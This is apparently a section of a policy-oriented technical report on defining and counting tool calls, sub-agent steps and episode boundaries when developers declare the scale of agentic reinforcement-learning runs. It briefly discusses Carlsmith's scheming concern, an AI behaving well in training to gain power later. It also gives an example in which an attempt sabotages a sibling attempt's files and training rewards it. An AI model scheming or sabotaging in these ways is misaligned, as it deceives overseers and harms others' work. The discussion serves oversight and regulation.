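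An inspector can count calls in the transcript, in the harness or at the boundary of the sandbox. The table shows all three counts for six constructed cases, along with the number of processes. The process counts assume that the harness starts a new process in the sandbox for each direct download, and they exclude the shell that launches the pipeline.

| Case | Requests in the transcript | Calls handled by the harness | Processes in the sandbox | Requests leaving the sandbox |
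|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate download requests | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One script using the harness's download tool | 1 | 201 | 1 | 200 |
| One script using Python's own web library | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| One script editing 200 local files | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One shell pipeline of four programs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 pages placed in the prompt beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tool calls are easiest to count in the transcript because the inspector needs only the stored tokens. This method can overcount by including text that looks like a call but never ran, such as a malformed request or an example in an explanation to the user. More often it undercounts, because it misses calls made inside a script.

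The layout of the transcript can also change the count. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting a conversation's history to a model. One gives requests and results their own messages, while the other packs the whole history into a single user message. (Three models scored about 6 to 8% higher with separate messages.) A program that counts assistant messages containing tool requests would find none of the earlier calls in the packed version. An inspector should therefore start from the tokens the policy generated, whatever message they appear in later.

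Counting in the harness catches nested calls only if they pass through the harness. In the table, the same download job counts as 201 calls when it uses the harness's own tool and one call when it uses Python's web library. A developer could get the lower count by removing the tool and giving the sandbox internet access.

The harness can also generate extra activity. To let scripts call tools in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for running its models, Mao and colleagues had to route every service call through the whole program. This launched 115 to 176 processes per task, while their notebook did the same kind of work in one persistent environment. A slow tool can raise the count too, because Anthropic's scripts stop waiting for a result after about four minutes and the model then typically retries the call.

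At the sandbox boundary, the 200 downloads are visible however the script makes them. But a full web browser also requests each page's images, style sheets and programs. With 50 such files per page, the 200 pages produce about 10,200 requests. One encrypted connection can carry many requests, so monitoring only connections doesn't show how many requests were made. To count them, the developer has to send the traffic through a proxy, a relay that can read it.

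The boundary count also misses all work inside the sandbox. It is zero for the median repair, which contacts nothing outside the sandbox. Training on web tasks could also produce a count of zero if the developer stores copies of the pages in the sandbox.

Counting processes does not solve this. A shell pipeline that selects lines from a log, keeps the errors, sorts them and counts duplicates starts four processes for what most programmers would call one command. A test suite may start hundreds. The 200-page script starts only one, and that would be true even if it downloaded many pages at once in separate threads.

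None of the counts includes pages that the developer fetched before the rollout and put in the prompt. Recording zero tool calls for these pages seems right if the developer chose them, because the policy practices reading pages but not finding them. Zero is misleading if the policy chose the pages in an earlier rollout, because the developer has then split one task into two.

### Calculators, automatic retrieval and programs that keep running

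A calculator only does work that the policy could in principle do itself, and it changes nothing outside. A training run on mathematics problems could therefore report a huge number of calls without teaching the policy to act on the world. This is a reason to exempt calculators, but the exemption would be hard to limit to them. The gpt-oss Python tool does arithmetic, but it also keeps variables and can run almost any program. Mao and colleagues describe a more limited tool, the hosted interpreter, in which code cannot call other tools. It would be safer to count all of these and let developers separately list calls to tools that keep no state and cannot reach anything outside.

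Some harnesses retrieve information without an explicit request. A harness that adds today's date to every prompt does so regardless of what the policy writes. But if a harness inserts a file's contents whenever the policy's reasoning mentions the file's name, training would reinforce mentioning useful files, and the policy would in effect have a file-reading tool that never appears as a tool call. The drafter can treat the policy's text as a request if different text would have changed what the harness fetched.

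A call to another model looks like any other call in the transcript. Counting it as one call is fair if that model only summarizes a page, but a model with its own tools is a sub-agent, and its steps need a separate rule. A model that plays a customer is harder to classify, because a question to a customer does not look like a tool call. Exempting such questions would let a developer connect a search engine to a model, call the combination a "user" and report no calls. It seems better to count messages that software or another model answers and leave out those that a person answers.

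A program can also keep running after the call that started it has returned. For example, a policy might start a program that checks a website every minute for eight hours. The call returns at once, but the program makes 480 requests, possibly including some after the rollout has ended. Anthropic keeps its code containers for 30 days after creation, and a later request can reopen one with its saved state. So an inspector needs to know when the developer shut down or deleted the sandbox, as well as when the rollout ended.

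### Which cap binds in training

A developer can also declare the maximum number of turns or calls that the harness allows, but a rollout may reach another limit first. Jayadas and colleagues ended each rollout at 10 turns or 8,192 tokens. The turn cap rarely took effect, but the token cap often did early in training.

One of their runs suggests why. At the start of that run, a rollout averaged 6.6 tool calls and 6,435 tokens, or about 975 tokens per call. At that rate, it would run out of tokens after about eight calls.

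A rollout that hit the token cap usually had no complete answer and scored 0. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that this pushed the policy towards shorter rollouts, though their evidence is a correlation. When the reward gave partial credit for sharing words with the correct answer, the average rollout fell to 3.4 calls and 3,694 tokens by the end of training. When only exact answers earned a reward, a run of similar length ended with an average of 6.2 calls and 6,031 tokens. Both runs fit the description "at most 10 turns", though one finished with nearly twice as many calls per rollout as the other.

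Their harness also shows why an inspector should count requests rather than results. It returned five passages for each query, each in its own block, so 6.6 searches produced about 33 blocks.

A token cap limits a policy's operations much less once the policy can write scripts, because most results never enter its context. In Mao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 used about 900 tokens per service call when it called services directly and about 290 when it used newly written scripts. A declaration that gives only the turn and token caps therefore does not firmly limit the number of operations.

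### A wording for "tool call"

The wording below combines the transcript count with the boundary count. It does not come from a published source.

A request is any text generated by the policy, in any channel, message or format, that causes software or another model instance to carry out an operation other than storing or scoring the text. If a message lists several actions or queries, each is a separate request. A request counts as one tool call unless it causes more than one outside operation, in which case each outside operation counts as a tool call. An outside operation is one use of a tool offered by the harness, of another model instance, or of a service outside the sandbox, including a copy of such a service inside the sandbox. Redirects, automatic retries and files that load with a page are part of the operation that caused them. If a request starts a program that keeps running,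 the program's operations belong to that request, even after the rollout ends.

If oᵢ is the number of outside operations set off by request i, the total is

tool calls = Σ max(1, oᵢ)

The 200-page job counts as 200 tool calls in each of its first three versions in the table. The median repair counts as four calls, the shell pipeline as one, and the eight-hour program as 480. In Mao and colleagues' notebook tests, GPT-5.4 would count as making about 60 calls per task instead of three.

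A developer could object that this makes simple scripts look alarming. Downloading 200 pages from a list takes no planning, while making 200 calls that each depend on the previous result may take a great deal. The objection is fair if the declaration caps only tool calls. If it also gives the number of turns, a reader can distinguish a script that makes 200 calls in two turns from a policy that makes 200 calls over 201 turns. Declaring the number of requests would also help, since the difference between requests and tool calls shows how much of the work took place inside scripts.

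The wording still leaves ways to lower the count. A developer can build a 20-step workflow into one tool, so that all 20 steps count as one call. An inspector would need a description of each tool, and preferably its code, to notice this. The developer can also save web pages as ordinary files in the sandbox, which replaces 200 outside operations with local file reads.

The largest remaining gap in the count is work done inside the sandbox. If the policy does the whole median repair in one script, the count falls from four to one, and a script that edits 200 files also counts as one. Counting every file operation would be no better, because ordinary programs open many files just to start up. The declaration could include the running time of the policy's code and the number of tokens the policy generated, but these could also understate the work, because a short loop can do a lot in a few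 seconds.

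## Counting the steps of parallel and nested sub-agents

A tool call can also start another model, which takes dozens or hundreds of steps using its own tools. Some developers now train models to delegate this way. If a main agent takes 15 steps and its sub-agents take 3,000 in total, someone has to decide which of these steps the declaration should count.

### How Moonshot trained a model to delegate

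Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a feature called Agent Swarm, in which one main agent directs many sub-agents at once. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report, describes the training. Besides ordinary tools such as web search, the main agent has one tool that creates a sub-agent with its own instructions and another that assigns the sub-agent a task. Each sub-agent works in a separate context and returns a single message, so the main agent receives the findings but not the searches that produced them.

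Training updates only the main agent. The sub-agents are frozen at earlier versions of the model, and the training software treats their reports as observations from the environment. The Kimi Team froze them for two reasons. The reward is a poor guide to which sub-agents to reinforce, because some may have failed even when the final answer is correct, and some may have worked well even when it is wrong. Training all the agents together also tends to be unstable.

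The main agent's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the main agent for starting sub-agents, because otherwise it may settle into doing all the work alone, which the Kimi Team call serial collapse. But the main agent can earn this reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which the team call spurious parallelism. To prevent this, they added r_finish, which rewards completed subtasks. The last term, r_perf, scores the result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result affects the reward.

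The Kimi Team also limited how long a rollout could run, using a measure they call critical steps. They divide a rollout into stages. In each stage t, the main agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents that work at the same time:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

S_main(t) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i. Only the longest-running sub-agent in each group adds to the sum. The measure approximates waiting time, and limiting it encourages the main agent to divide work evenly among many sub-agents. The average number of sub-agents working in parallel rose during training.

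### One rollout, three counts

Suppose a main agent takes 15 steps, where a step is one use of a tool. Ten are searches and five are delegations. Each delegation starts 20 sub-agents, which take 30 steps on average, and the longest-running one in each group takes 60. There are at least three ways to count this constructed rollout:

- The main agent alone takes 15 steps.
- The critical steps are 15 + 5 × 60 = 315.
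- The total steps are 15 + 5 × 20 × 30 = 3,015.

A developer who trains the way Moonshot did can truthfully declare 15 steps, because the frozen sub-agents are not being trained and are therefore part of the environment, not the policy. If every step contains 400 generated tokens, the update uses the main agent's 6,000 tokens and leaves out the sub-agents' 1.2 million, just as it would leave out the text of a web page.

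The wordings from earlier sections do not prevent this. A turn ends when text from another model instance enters the policy's context, so the sub-agents' own turns do not count. Under the wording for tool calls, the total is 110 (ten searches and 100 uses of another model instance), which excludes the work those instances do.

The main agent gets its reward after the sub-agents have taken 3,000 steps, and it learns to choose delegations whose value depends on those steps. Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger comes from planning towards a distant reward, and the reward is equally distant whether the sub-agents are frozen or trained. The division of labour also may not last after training. In the Kimi Team's tests, the sub-agents were instances of K2.5 too, so the same model played both roles. A regulator interested only in which actions training reinforces might still accept the lower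 count of 15, because the run gives the policy no direct practice in carrying out the subtasks.

### Product limits and training limits

The most widely quoted figures for Moonshot's swarms describe the product. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 "tool calls", which it later calls "coordinated steps". For Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, with 15 steps for the main agent. The same page gives "more than 4,000 tool calls" in one place and "up to 4,000 steps" in another, so it is unclear whether 4,000 is a limit or a number that tasks exceed.

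Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, K3 now runs the feature, and the limits are still 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), gives no separate limit for swarms, but in one of its examples more than 20 sub-agents ran at once to analyze gravitational-wave data.

| System | What the limit governs | Sub-agents | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
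| Kimi K2.5 | Product | 100 | 1,500 in total |
| Kimi K2.6 | Product | 300 | 4,000 in total, 15 for the main agent |
| Kimi K3 | Product | 300 | 4,000 in total |
| Kimi K2.5 | Test on BrowseComp | – | 15 for the main agent, 100 for each sub-agent |
| Kimi K2.5 | Test on WideSearch | – | 100 for the main agent, 100 for each sub-agent |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot's in-house test | – | 100 for the main agent, 50 for each sub-agent |

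(BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch asks for large tables of information.)

None of these is a training limit. The Kimi Team report that they constrained training by critical steps, but they do not publish the number. Their software could manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, but that is the capacity of the whole run, not the size of a rollout. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, likewise treats Moonshot's swarm sizes as claims about deployment, which nobody has independently reproduced as a record of training. Moonshot did not present "300 sub-agents, 4,000 steps" as a description of how it trained K2.6, so a regulator would be wrong to record it as one.

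Step limits for each agent also give little indication of the total number of steps in a rollout. Under the BrowseComp limits, a rollout can have at most 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515 critical steps, but the total depends on how many sub-agents each delegation may start. If each could start 100, the total could reach 150,015 steps.

### Training the sub-agents as well

Neither the main agent nor the sub-agents have to be frozen during training. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEAD-RL, a method that trains both. The two roles share one set of weights but get different instructions, and each update uses the text of both.

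LEAD-RL assigns credit by judging each sub-agent's report separately. A second model labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can receive a positive advantage but not a negative one, and the reverse is true of a harmful report. A neutral report takes the team's advantage. If the team fails, a sub-agent with a helpful report gets an advantage of zero, so a developer whose declaration counted only "steps that training reinforced or discouraged" could leave out all of that sub-agent's steps. The same wording would also leave out an entire rollout whenever every attempt at a question earned the same reward.

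Wu and colleagues measure the size of a rollout with two counts. N_M is the number of tool-using steps the main agent takes, counting each delegation as one step however many sub-agents it starts. N_S(g,i) is the number of such steps sub-agent i takes in delegation g.

C_seq = N_M + Σ_g Σᵢ N_S(g,i)

C_crit = N_M + Σ_g maxᵢ N_S(g,i)

This reference calls the sequential-equivalent count "total steps". The critical-path count follows Moonshot's idea. Dividing total steps by the critical-path count gives an idealized speedup, which is about 9.6 (3,015 / 315) in the constructed example.

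Both formulas omit the step in which a sub-agent submits its report. Counting that step for each of the 100 sub-agents in the example would raise the total only from 3,015 to 3,115, but if a sub-agent searches once and then reports, the formulas miss half its steps. The formulas also omit verification. LEAD-RL makes further calls to the same model to check each report before it reaches the main agent, and to check the final answer.

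On BrowseComp, Wu and colleagues compared a model trained only to imitate examples with three versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The last column below is a rough estimate that multiplies the average critical-path cost by the average speedup.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Speedup | Total steps per question (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 | 545 |
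| Main agent only, sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 | 600 |
| Both roles, same credit for all | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 | 450 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 | 420 |

The version with frozen sub-agents has the most steps on either measure, but it is the only one of the three reinforcement learning runs whose developer could leave the sub-agents out of the policy's count. It is also the least accurate, which suggests that freezing sub-agents just to lower a declared number may reduce accuracy. This is only one experiment, however, and Moonshot got good results from frozen sub-agents with a larger model and a different reward. On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with a swarm.

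The counts during training differed from these test results. By the thirtieth update, the critical path averaged about 296 steps with frozen sub-agents, 226 with shared credit and 132 with LEAD-RL. The first two had grown quickly from lower starting points. LEAD-RL's began to climb faster after about 50 updates, without a lasting gain in accuracy. A declaration based on the first few updates would have been too low for all three. The only firm limit Wu and colleagues give for training is 16 sub-agents per rollout, far fewer than Moonshot advertises.

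### Sub-agents that start sub-agents

Nesting depth is the number of delegations between the main agent and the most distant instance working for it. Most current software keeps it at one. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, only the main agent has delegation tools in mainstream harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. Moonshot's test set-up also gives those tools only to the main agent. But the Kimi Team's training software lets any task start further rollouts, which can start others, so the software itself does not limit the depth to one.

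None of the published formulas handles greater depth, because each counts only the steps a sub-agent takes itself. Suppose every sub-agent in the example uses three of its steps to start ten helpers each time, and every helper takes 20 steps. Read literally, the formulas still give 315 and 3,015. To include the helpers, the count has to work its way down the tree:

total(a) = own steps of a + the total of every instance that a starts

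critical(a) = own steps of a + the largest critical count in each group that a starts

Each sub-agent now averages 30 + 3 × 10 × 20 = 630 steps in total, so the whole rollout has 15 + 100 × 630 = 63,015 steps. The longest sub-agent in each group has 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 critical steps, so the rollout has 15 + 5 × 120 = 615 critical steps.

A cap on nesting depth would be easy to meet without reducing the work done. A sub-agent that needs helpers could request them in its report, and the main agent could start them. This would bring the depth back to one, with nearly the same work and a few extra steps for the main agent. Depth is more useful as a warning that a count may have missed a level of sub-agents.

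### How to lower each count

Critical steps fall when the main agent splits the same work among more parallel sub-agents. In the original example, each delegation involves 600 sub-agent steps. If 100 sub-agents share them equally, each takes six, and the critical steps drop from 315 to 45 while the total stays at 3,015. This works only when the parts of the task do not depend on each other, and in practice the extra sub-agents would probably repeat some work. The Kimi Team chose the measure because it encourages splitting work this way. They point out that needless sub-agents bring little benefit under it, which is true, but a delegation could still start 1,000 sub-agents of up to 60 steps each and add no more to the critical count than in the original example.

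A developer can also make sub-agents that run in sequence look as if they run in parallel. Suppose 20 sub-agents start together, but each waits for a file from the one before it and then takes 30 steps. The real chain is 600 steps long. Moonshot's formula would give 30 plus the steps a sub-agent spends waiting, which may add little because a single "wait" command can last hours. The formula can also overcount, because it assumes that the main agent is idle while its sub-agents work. To find the longest chain, an inspector needs to know which steps used the results of which others. Zhang proposes a record of this kind, a graph of events that includes every start, delegation, message and return.

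Total steps resist widening but not packing. Moonshot's instructions to the main agent mention that its search tool accepts several queries at once. If each sub-agent puts five queries into every search, its average falls from 30 steps to six, and the total falls from 3,015 to 615. (Scripts pack far more into a step, as the section on tool calls described.)

If only the policy's steps count, the simplest way for a developer to lower the count is to freeze a copy of the model and have the copy do the work of the sub-agents. The developer could replace the copy with the newest weights after every update, so that the sub-agents are fixed within each rollout but keep up with the policy across the run. The sub-agents' own steps would never enter an update, but anything the main agent learned about searching would reach them through the shared weights.

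A rule that counted copies of the policy but ignored other models would not help much, because a main agent can give work to sub-agents that run on other models. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested main agents that choose a model for each sub-agent from a list. They barred the main agent from using tools itself, which shows that a main agent can direct a whole task without making an ordinary tool call.

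The number of sub-agents does not measure the work well either. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model but did not save the most time. Spurious parallelism also inflates the number, and r_finish may not remove it entirely, since trivial subtasks are easy to complete. The average number of steps per sub-agent is a worse measure, because adding 900 one-step sub-agents to the 100 in the example would cut it from 30 to 3.9 even though the total work would have grown. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant sub-agents similarly raise their speedup figure, and they read it alongside accuracy, critical steps and tokens.

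### Which numbers to declare together

The table applies these changes to the example, one at a time. The last two rows assume that the developer trains the sub-agents. The tool call counts use the wording from the previous section, extended to text that any instance generates.

| Version | Policy's steps | Critical steps | Total steps | Tool calls | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents trained | 3,015 | 315 | 3,015 | 3,110 | 100 |
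| Sub-agents frozen | 15 | 315 | 3,015 | 3,110 | 100 |
| 100 sub-agents per delegation, six steps each | 3,015 | 45 | 3,015 | 3,510 | 500 |
| Five queries in each sub-agent step | 615 | 75 | 615 | 3,110 | 100 |

None of the three changes lowers the number of tool calls, so that is the best single figure here, provided it covers the sub-agents. The extension needs a rule about whose text counts. The following wording does not come from a published source:

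The counts for a rollout include every model instance that the policy starts, directly or through another instance, and every instance that the harness starts in response to text from any of them. This applies whichever model the instance runs and whether or not training changes its weights. Instances that only score the rollout do not count.

Without the clause about the harness, a developer could have the harness start 20 searchers whenever the policy asks a question, and argue that the policy started none. The clause also covers LEAD-RL's checks on reports. Models that act as opponents or independent partners, rather than working for the policy, need separate rules.

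A declaration could then give these figures:

- tool calls and turns by all instances together;
- turns by the main agent alone;
- turns on the longest chain that cannot run in parallel;
- the number of instances, the largest number working at once and the nesting depth;
- tokens generated by all instances;
- the share of those tokens that enters the weight updates.

Turns are a better unit than steps here because they include reports and final answers. In the example, counting turns raises the total from 3,015 to 3,116 and the longest chain from 315 to 321. If each turn contains 400 tokens, the share of tokens that enters the updates is about 0.5% with frozen sub-agents and close to 100% with trained ones. A developer can legitimately use this share to show that the run did not train the sub-agents, while still counting their work in the other lines.

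The developer should give the median and highest value of each count for each stage of the run, since LEAD-RL's critical path grew as training continued. Keeping these records need not be difficult when sub-agents run on the developer's own machines. The Kimi Team already runs a relay that stores model requests and responses for environments that can reach the model only through a standard interface. But if a sub-agent runs on another company's servers, the developer may see only the task it sent and the report it received. A rule would have to either require the other company to supply the counts or bar such sub-agents from declared training runs.

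## Deciding where an episode begins and ends

The counts of turns, tool calls and sub-agent steps each cover a single rollout, so a developer can lower all of them by ending the rollout sooner and starting another. A figure of 20 turns per episode means little without a rule for where an episode starts and ends. Episode length also matters because the argument by Cohen and colleagues depends on how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning.

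### Five places to draw the line

Suppose a policy runs a simulated online shop and takes 20 turns per simulated day. The training software receives each day's text as a separate sample. Every five days the harness restores the policy's computer to a clean state, but the shop keeps its customers and accounts. A time limit stops the rollout after ten days, and the next rollout continues with the same shop. The season ends on day 30, which the simulator treats as the end of the task, and a second season follows with the same customers. The scoring program credits the total profit from both seasons to every output in both.

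| Boundary | An episode ends when | Turns in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | the software closes one unit of training text | 20 |
| Environment reset | the harness restores a starting condition | 100 |
| Time limit | a set number of steps or minutes runs out | 200 |
| Terminal state | the task reaches a point after which nothing more can happen in it | 600 |
| Credit span | no later reward affects the output's advantage | 1,200 |

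All five numbers describe the same constructed run. The first is closest to how researchers who train language models use the word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, define an episode as one full response, from its first token to an end-of-sequence token or a maximum length. That works well when the model answers a question and gets a score. It works badly for the shop, where a day's text is only a convenient amount to process at once. (A harness that summarizes earlier text to save space may also cut one task into several samples.)

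Yang and colleagues point out another difference from older reinforcement learning. In a game, the environment usually ends the episode, whereas a language model ends its own response by generating the end token, so the length depends partly on what the policy has learned. A developer can set a maximum length in advance but can only measure the typical length afterwards.

A reset is a weak boundary between episodes because something may carry over from one to the next. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets to a fresh starting state after every episode, but the model keeps the transcript of all earlier episodes.

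### What happens when time runs out

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that gives training software a standard way to connect to environments. The library distinguishes termination, when the task reaches a state that ends the episode, such as success or failure, from truncation, when a time limit stops a task that could have continued.

Whether an episode is terminated or truncated changes what the policy learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates after the last lap, the policy loses no reward for driving in a way that would crash the car just past the finish line. Truncating the episode there instead trains the policy to drive as though the race went on.

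This happens through the critic, the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. For a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the software trains the critic towards a target:

target = r, if the episode terminates

target = r + γ · v(s′), if it continues or the time limit cuts it off

Here v(s′) is the critic's estimate of the next state's value. Suppose a reckless final move earns 1.2 and leaves the car about to crash, while a careful one earns 1.0 and leaves it able to earn about 50 more. With γ at 0.99, termination gives targets of 1.2 for the reckless move and 1.0 for the careful one, so training favors the reckless move. Truncation gives 1.2 and 1.0 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so training favors the careful move. The rollout contains no reward after the cutoff in either case, but under truncation the target includes the critic's estimate of later reward.

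*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) tested both treatments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the limit counted as a real ending and the robot could observe the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. When the software estimated the value past the limit, a robot trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The paper converts these figures to about two seconds of training per episode and two hours of hopping.

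The same contrast appeared in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, and a limit of three steps. A policy that was given the remaining time stayed put when it was too far away to reach either goal. A policy trained with estimates of reward past the limit always headed for the larger prize, even from squares where it could not arrive before the cutoff. Describing both runs as "three steps per episode" would be accurate but would omit this difference in training.

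Most language model training does not yet work this way. Yang and colleagues find that it mostly uses complete scores instead of estimates of future reward, and often has no critic. Training then treats the limit as the end of the episode. ThinkPrune, one method in their survey, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds the limit. But longer agent tasks may make critics more attractive, and developers do not always report what happens at the limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, found that the treatment of time limits affects the final policy and often goes undocumented. A declaration therefore needs to state how training treats episodes that reach the limit.

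### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, on whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the developer has decided to call an episode, with a reward at its end, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize.

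Developers often choose episodes that match the span over which training pushes the model to optimize, but the two can differ. For example, someone who called each predicted token an episode and assumed the two matched would wrongly conclude that training never pushes a language model to prepare for later tokens. As Carlsmith understands it, the standard architecture gives the model an incentive to use some of its computation for later tokens.

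Carlsmith also gives an upper bound on episode length. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the weights could have depended on anything that happened after 1 July. For an output produced in June, the bound is at most a month. The bound is useful because an inspector can check it from dates alone, but it is far too loose to distinguish training on five-minute tasks from training on month-long ones.

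The bound applies to pressure from training and does not limit the goals the model learns. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to maximize gold coins over all time, if pursuing that goal got it just as much reward in the ten minutes.

In a comment under Carlsmith's post, a reader objects that the concept is confused. The reader argues that the definition identifies only which events cause the updates, not what those updates encourage. A developer could reward signs that the model cares about the distant future, perhaps by inspecting its internal workings, and the reward would arrive within minutes. Calling that "no direct pressure" towards long-term goals would be misleading. The reader suggests the term "incentivizing episode" for the events that cause the updates.

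Carlsmith already accepts part of this, agreeing that if a longer-term goal earns more reward inside the window, it is natural to say training directly pressures the model towards that goal. But Carlsmith still classes the goal as "beyond-episode". The remaining dispute is partly about words, and the reader's wording is better for a declaration because a developer can report which consequences fed into the updates, while nobody can yet tell from that information what the trained model will pursue.

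### A game against one's own next move

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a small experiment that tests whether training stays within a declared boundary. An agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

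| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so training should credit each move only with its immediate reward. If each step really is a separate episode, the agent should learn to defect.

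With REINFORCE, a basic method that updates the policy much as the first section described, it did. Cooperation almost never took hold. The reason is that the benefit inherited from the previous move is the same whatever the agent does now. Call it c. Averaged over the agent's possible moves a, its effect on the weights is

Σ p(a) · c · ∇ log p(a) = c · ∇ Σ p(a) = c · ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a reward that doesn't depend on the choice raises and lowers them equally. Single updates are noisy, but the inherited benefit cancels out on average.

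With Q-learning, however, the agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though the discount factor was still 0. Q-learning averages the rewards each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher average. Here it also picked at random 10% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for −1/2, so the averages make cooperation look about as good as defection. The agent learned to cooperate only when it started with one artificial memory of defecting and getting −1/2, and the game began as though it had just cooperated. Without that preparation, it always learned to defect.

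Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, after every interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They ranked learners by reward on the interval's last step. A learner that has been cooperating starts that step with an advantage over one that has been defecting. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own updates still did not take the next step into account.

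Agents sometimes cooperated even when the interval was a single step, so a longer horizon for selection cannot fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to the link between an agent's current habits and the state those habits have just produced. When they used REINFORCE for the outer selection loop instead, agents cooperated only with intervals longer than one step.

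To fix this, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. This brought cooperation close to the original level, except in one setting with ten learners and one-step intervals, where it reached 20%. The rotation did not work in their more complicated simulation of a news recommender.

### A two-part test

The results suggest a definition based on what training does with a reward. The test below does not come from a published source:

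*An output and a reward belong to the same episode if the output can influence the reward and the reward enters that output's advantage.*

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode in this sense may not match a transcript. If a policy does some work and then gets a separate reward for checking it honestly, the work and the check are two episodes, even if they are in the same transcript. Several transcripts can also form one episode if they contribute to a shared reward.

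"Share reward" leaves open what to do about rewards that affect an output's advantage only as a point of comparison, which is why the test has two parts. They give four combinations:

| | The reward enters the output's advantage | The reward does not enter it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output can influence the reward** | First request in the median repair, and the final test score | A move in Krueger's game, and the next step's reward |
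| **The output cannot influence the reward** | One attempt at a task, and the score of another attempt in its group | One attempt, and the score of an unrelated task |

**Influence and credit.** The request for the file and the final test score belong to the same episode, however many resets or training samples lie between them, because the request helps the policy earn the score and the score reinforces the request.

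**Credit without influence.** Under GRPO, which Yang and colleagues name as one of the two dominant methods, attempts usually affect each other's credit but not each other's scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so every score in the group affects every attempt's advantage. In the first section's example, two successes in eight attempts each got an advantage of 0.75. If one of them had failed, the other would have got 0.875. But if the attempts run in separate sandboxes, none can change another's score, and the comparison cancels out on average by the same argument as in Krueger's game, so the eight attempts are eight episodes.

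The answer changes if the attempts share a folder they can all write to. If one attempt deleted another's files and turned that attempt's success into a failure, the first attempt's advantage would rise by 0.125, so training would reward the sabotage. Both parts of the test now hold, so the group is one episode. An inspector would need to know how the developer isolated the attempts as well as how the software computed the baseline.

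**Influence without credit.** Each move in Krueger's game changes the next reward by 1, but with a discount factor of 0 that reward never enters the earlier move's advantage. The test therefore puts the moves in separate episodes, which fits the result with REINFORCE. The second part of the test also keeps a whole training run from being merged into one episode. Every update changes the weights, which affect all later outputs and rewards, so each output loosely influences everything after it. But a reward that arrives after an output's last update can't have entered that output's advantage, and the times in the log show this.

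Two unrelated tasks that share neither a sandbox nor a group are separate episodes under any sensible rule, even if the software processes them in the same batch.

### Where the test fails

Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot is an awkward case for this test. When the time limit stops a rollout, the advantage includes the critic's estimate of later reward, but the rollout produces no later reward. The critic learned its estimate from other rollouts, whose rewards this output could not influence. Read strictly, the test ends the episode at the cutoff, even though training rewarded the robot for staying upright beyond it. The rule therefore has to treat an estimate of later reward as actual reward.

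Q-learning does not compute an advantage that a reward could enter, and its averaged value estimates can favour cooperation across a boundary that the discount factor was supposed to enforce. This is a small problem for now, since methods of this type remain largely unexplored for language models, according to Yang and colleagues.

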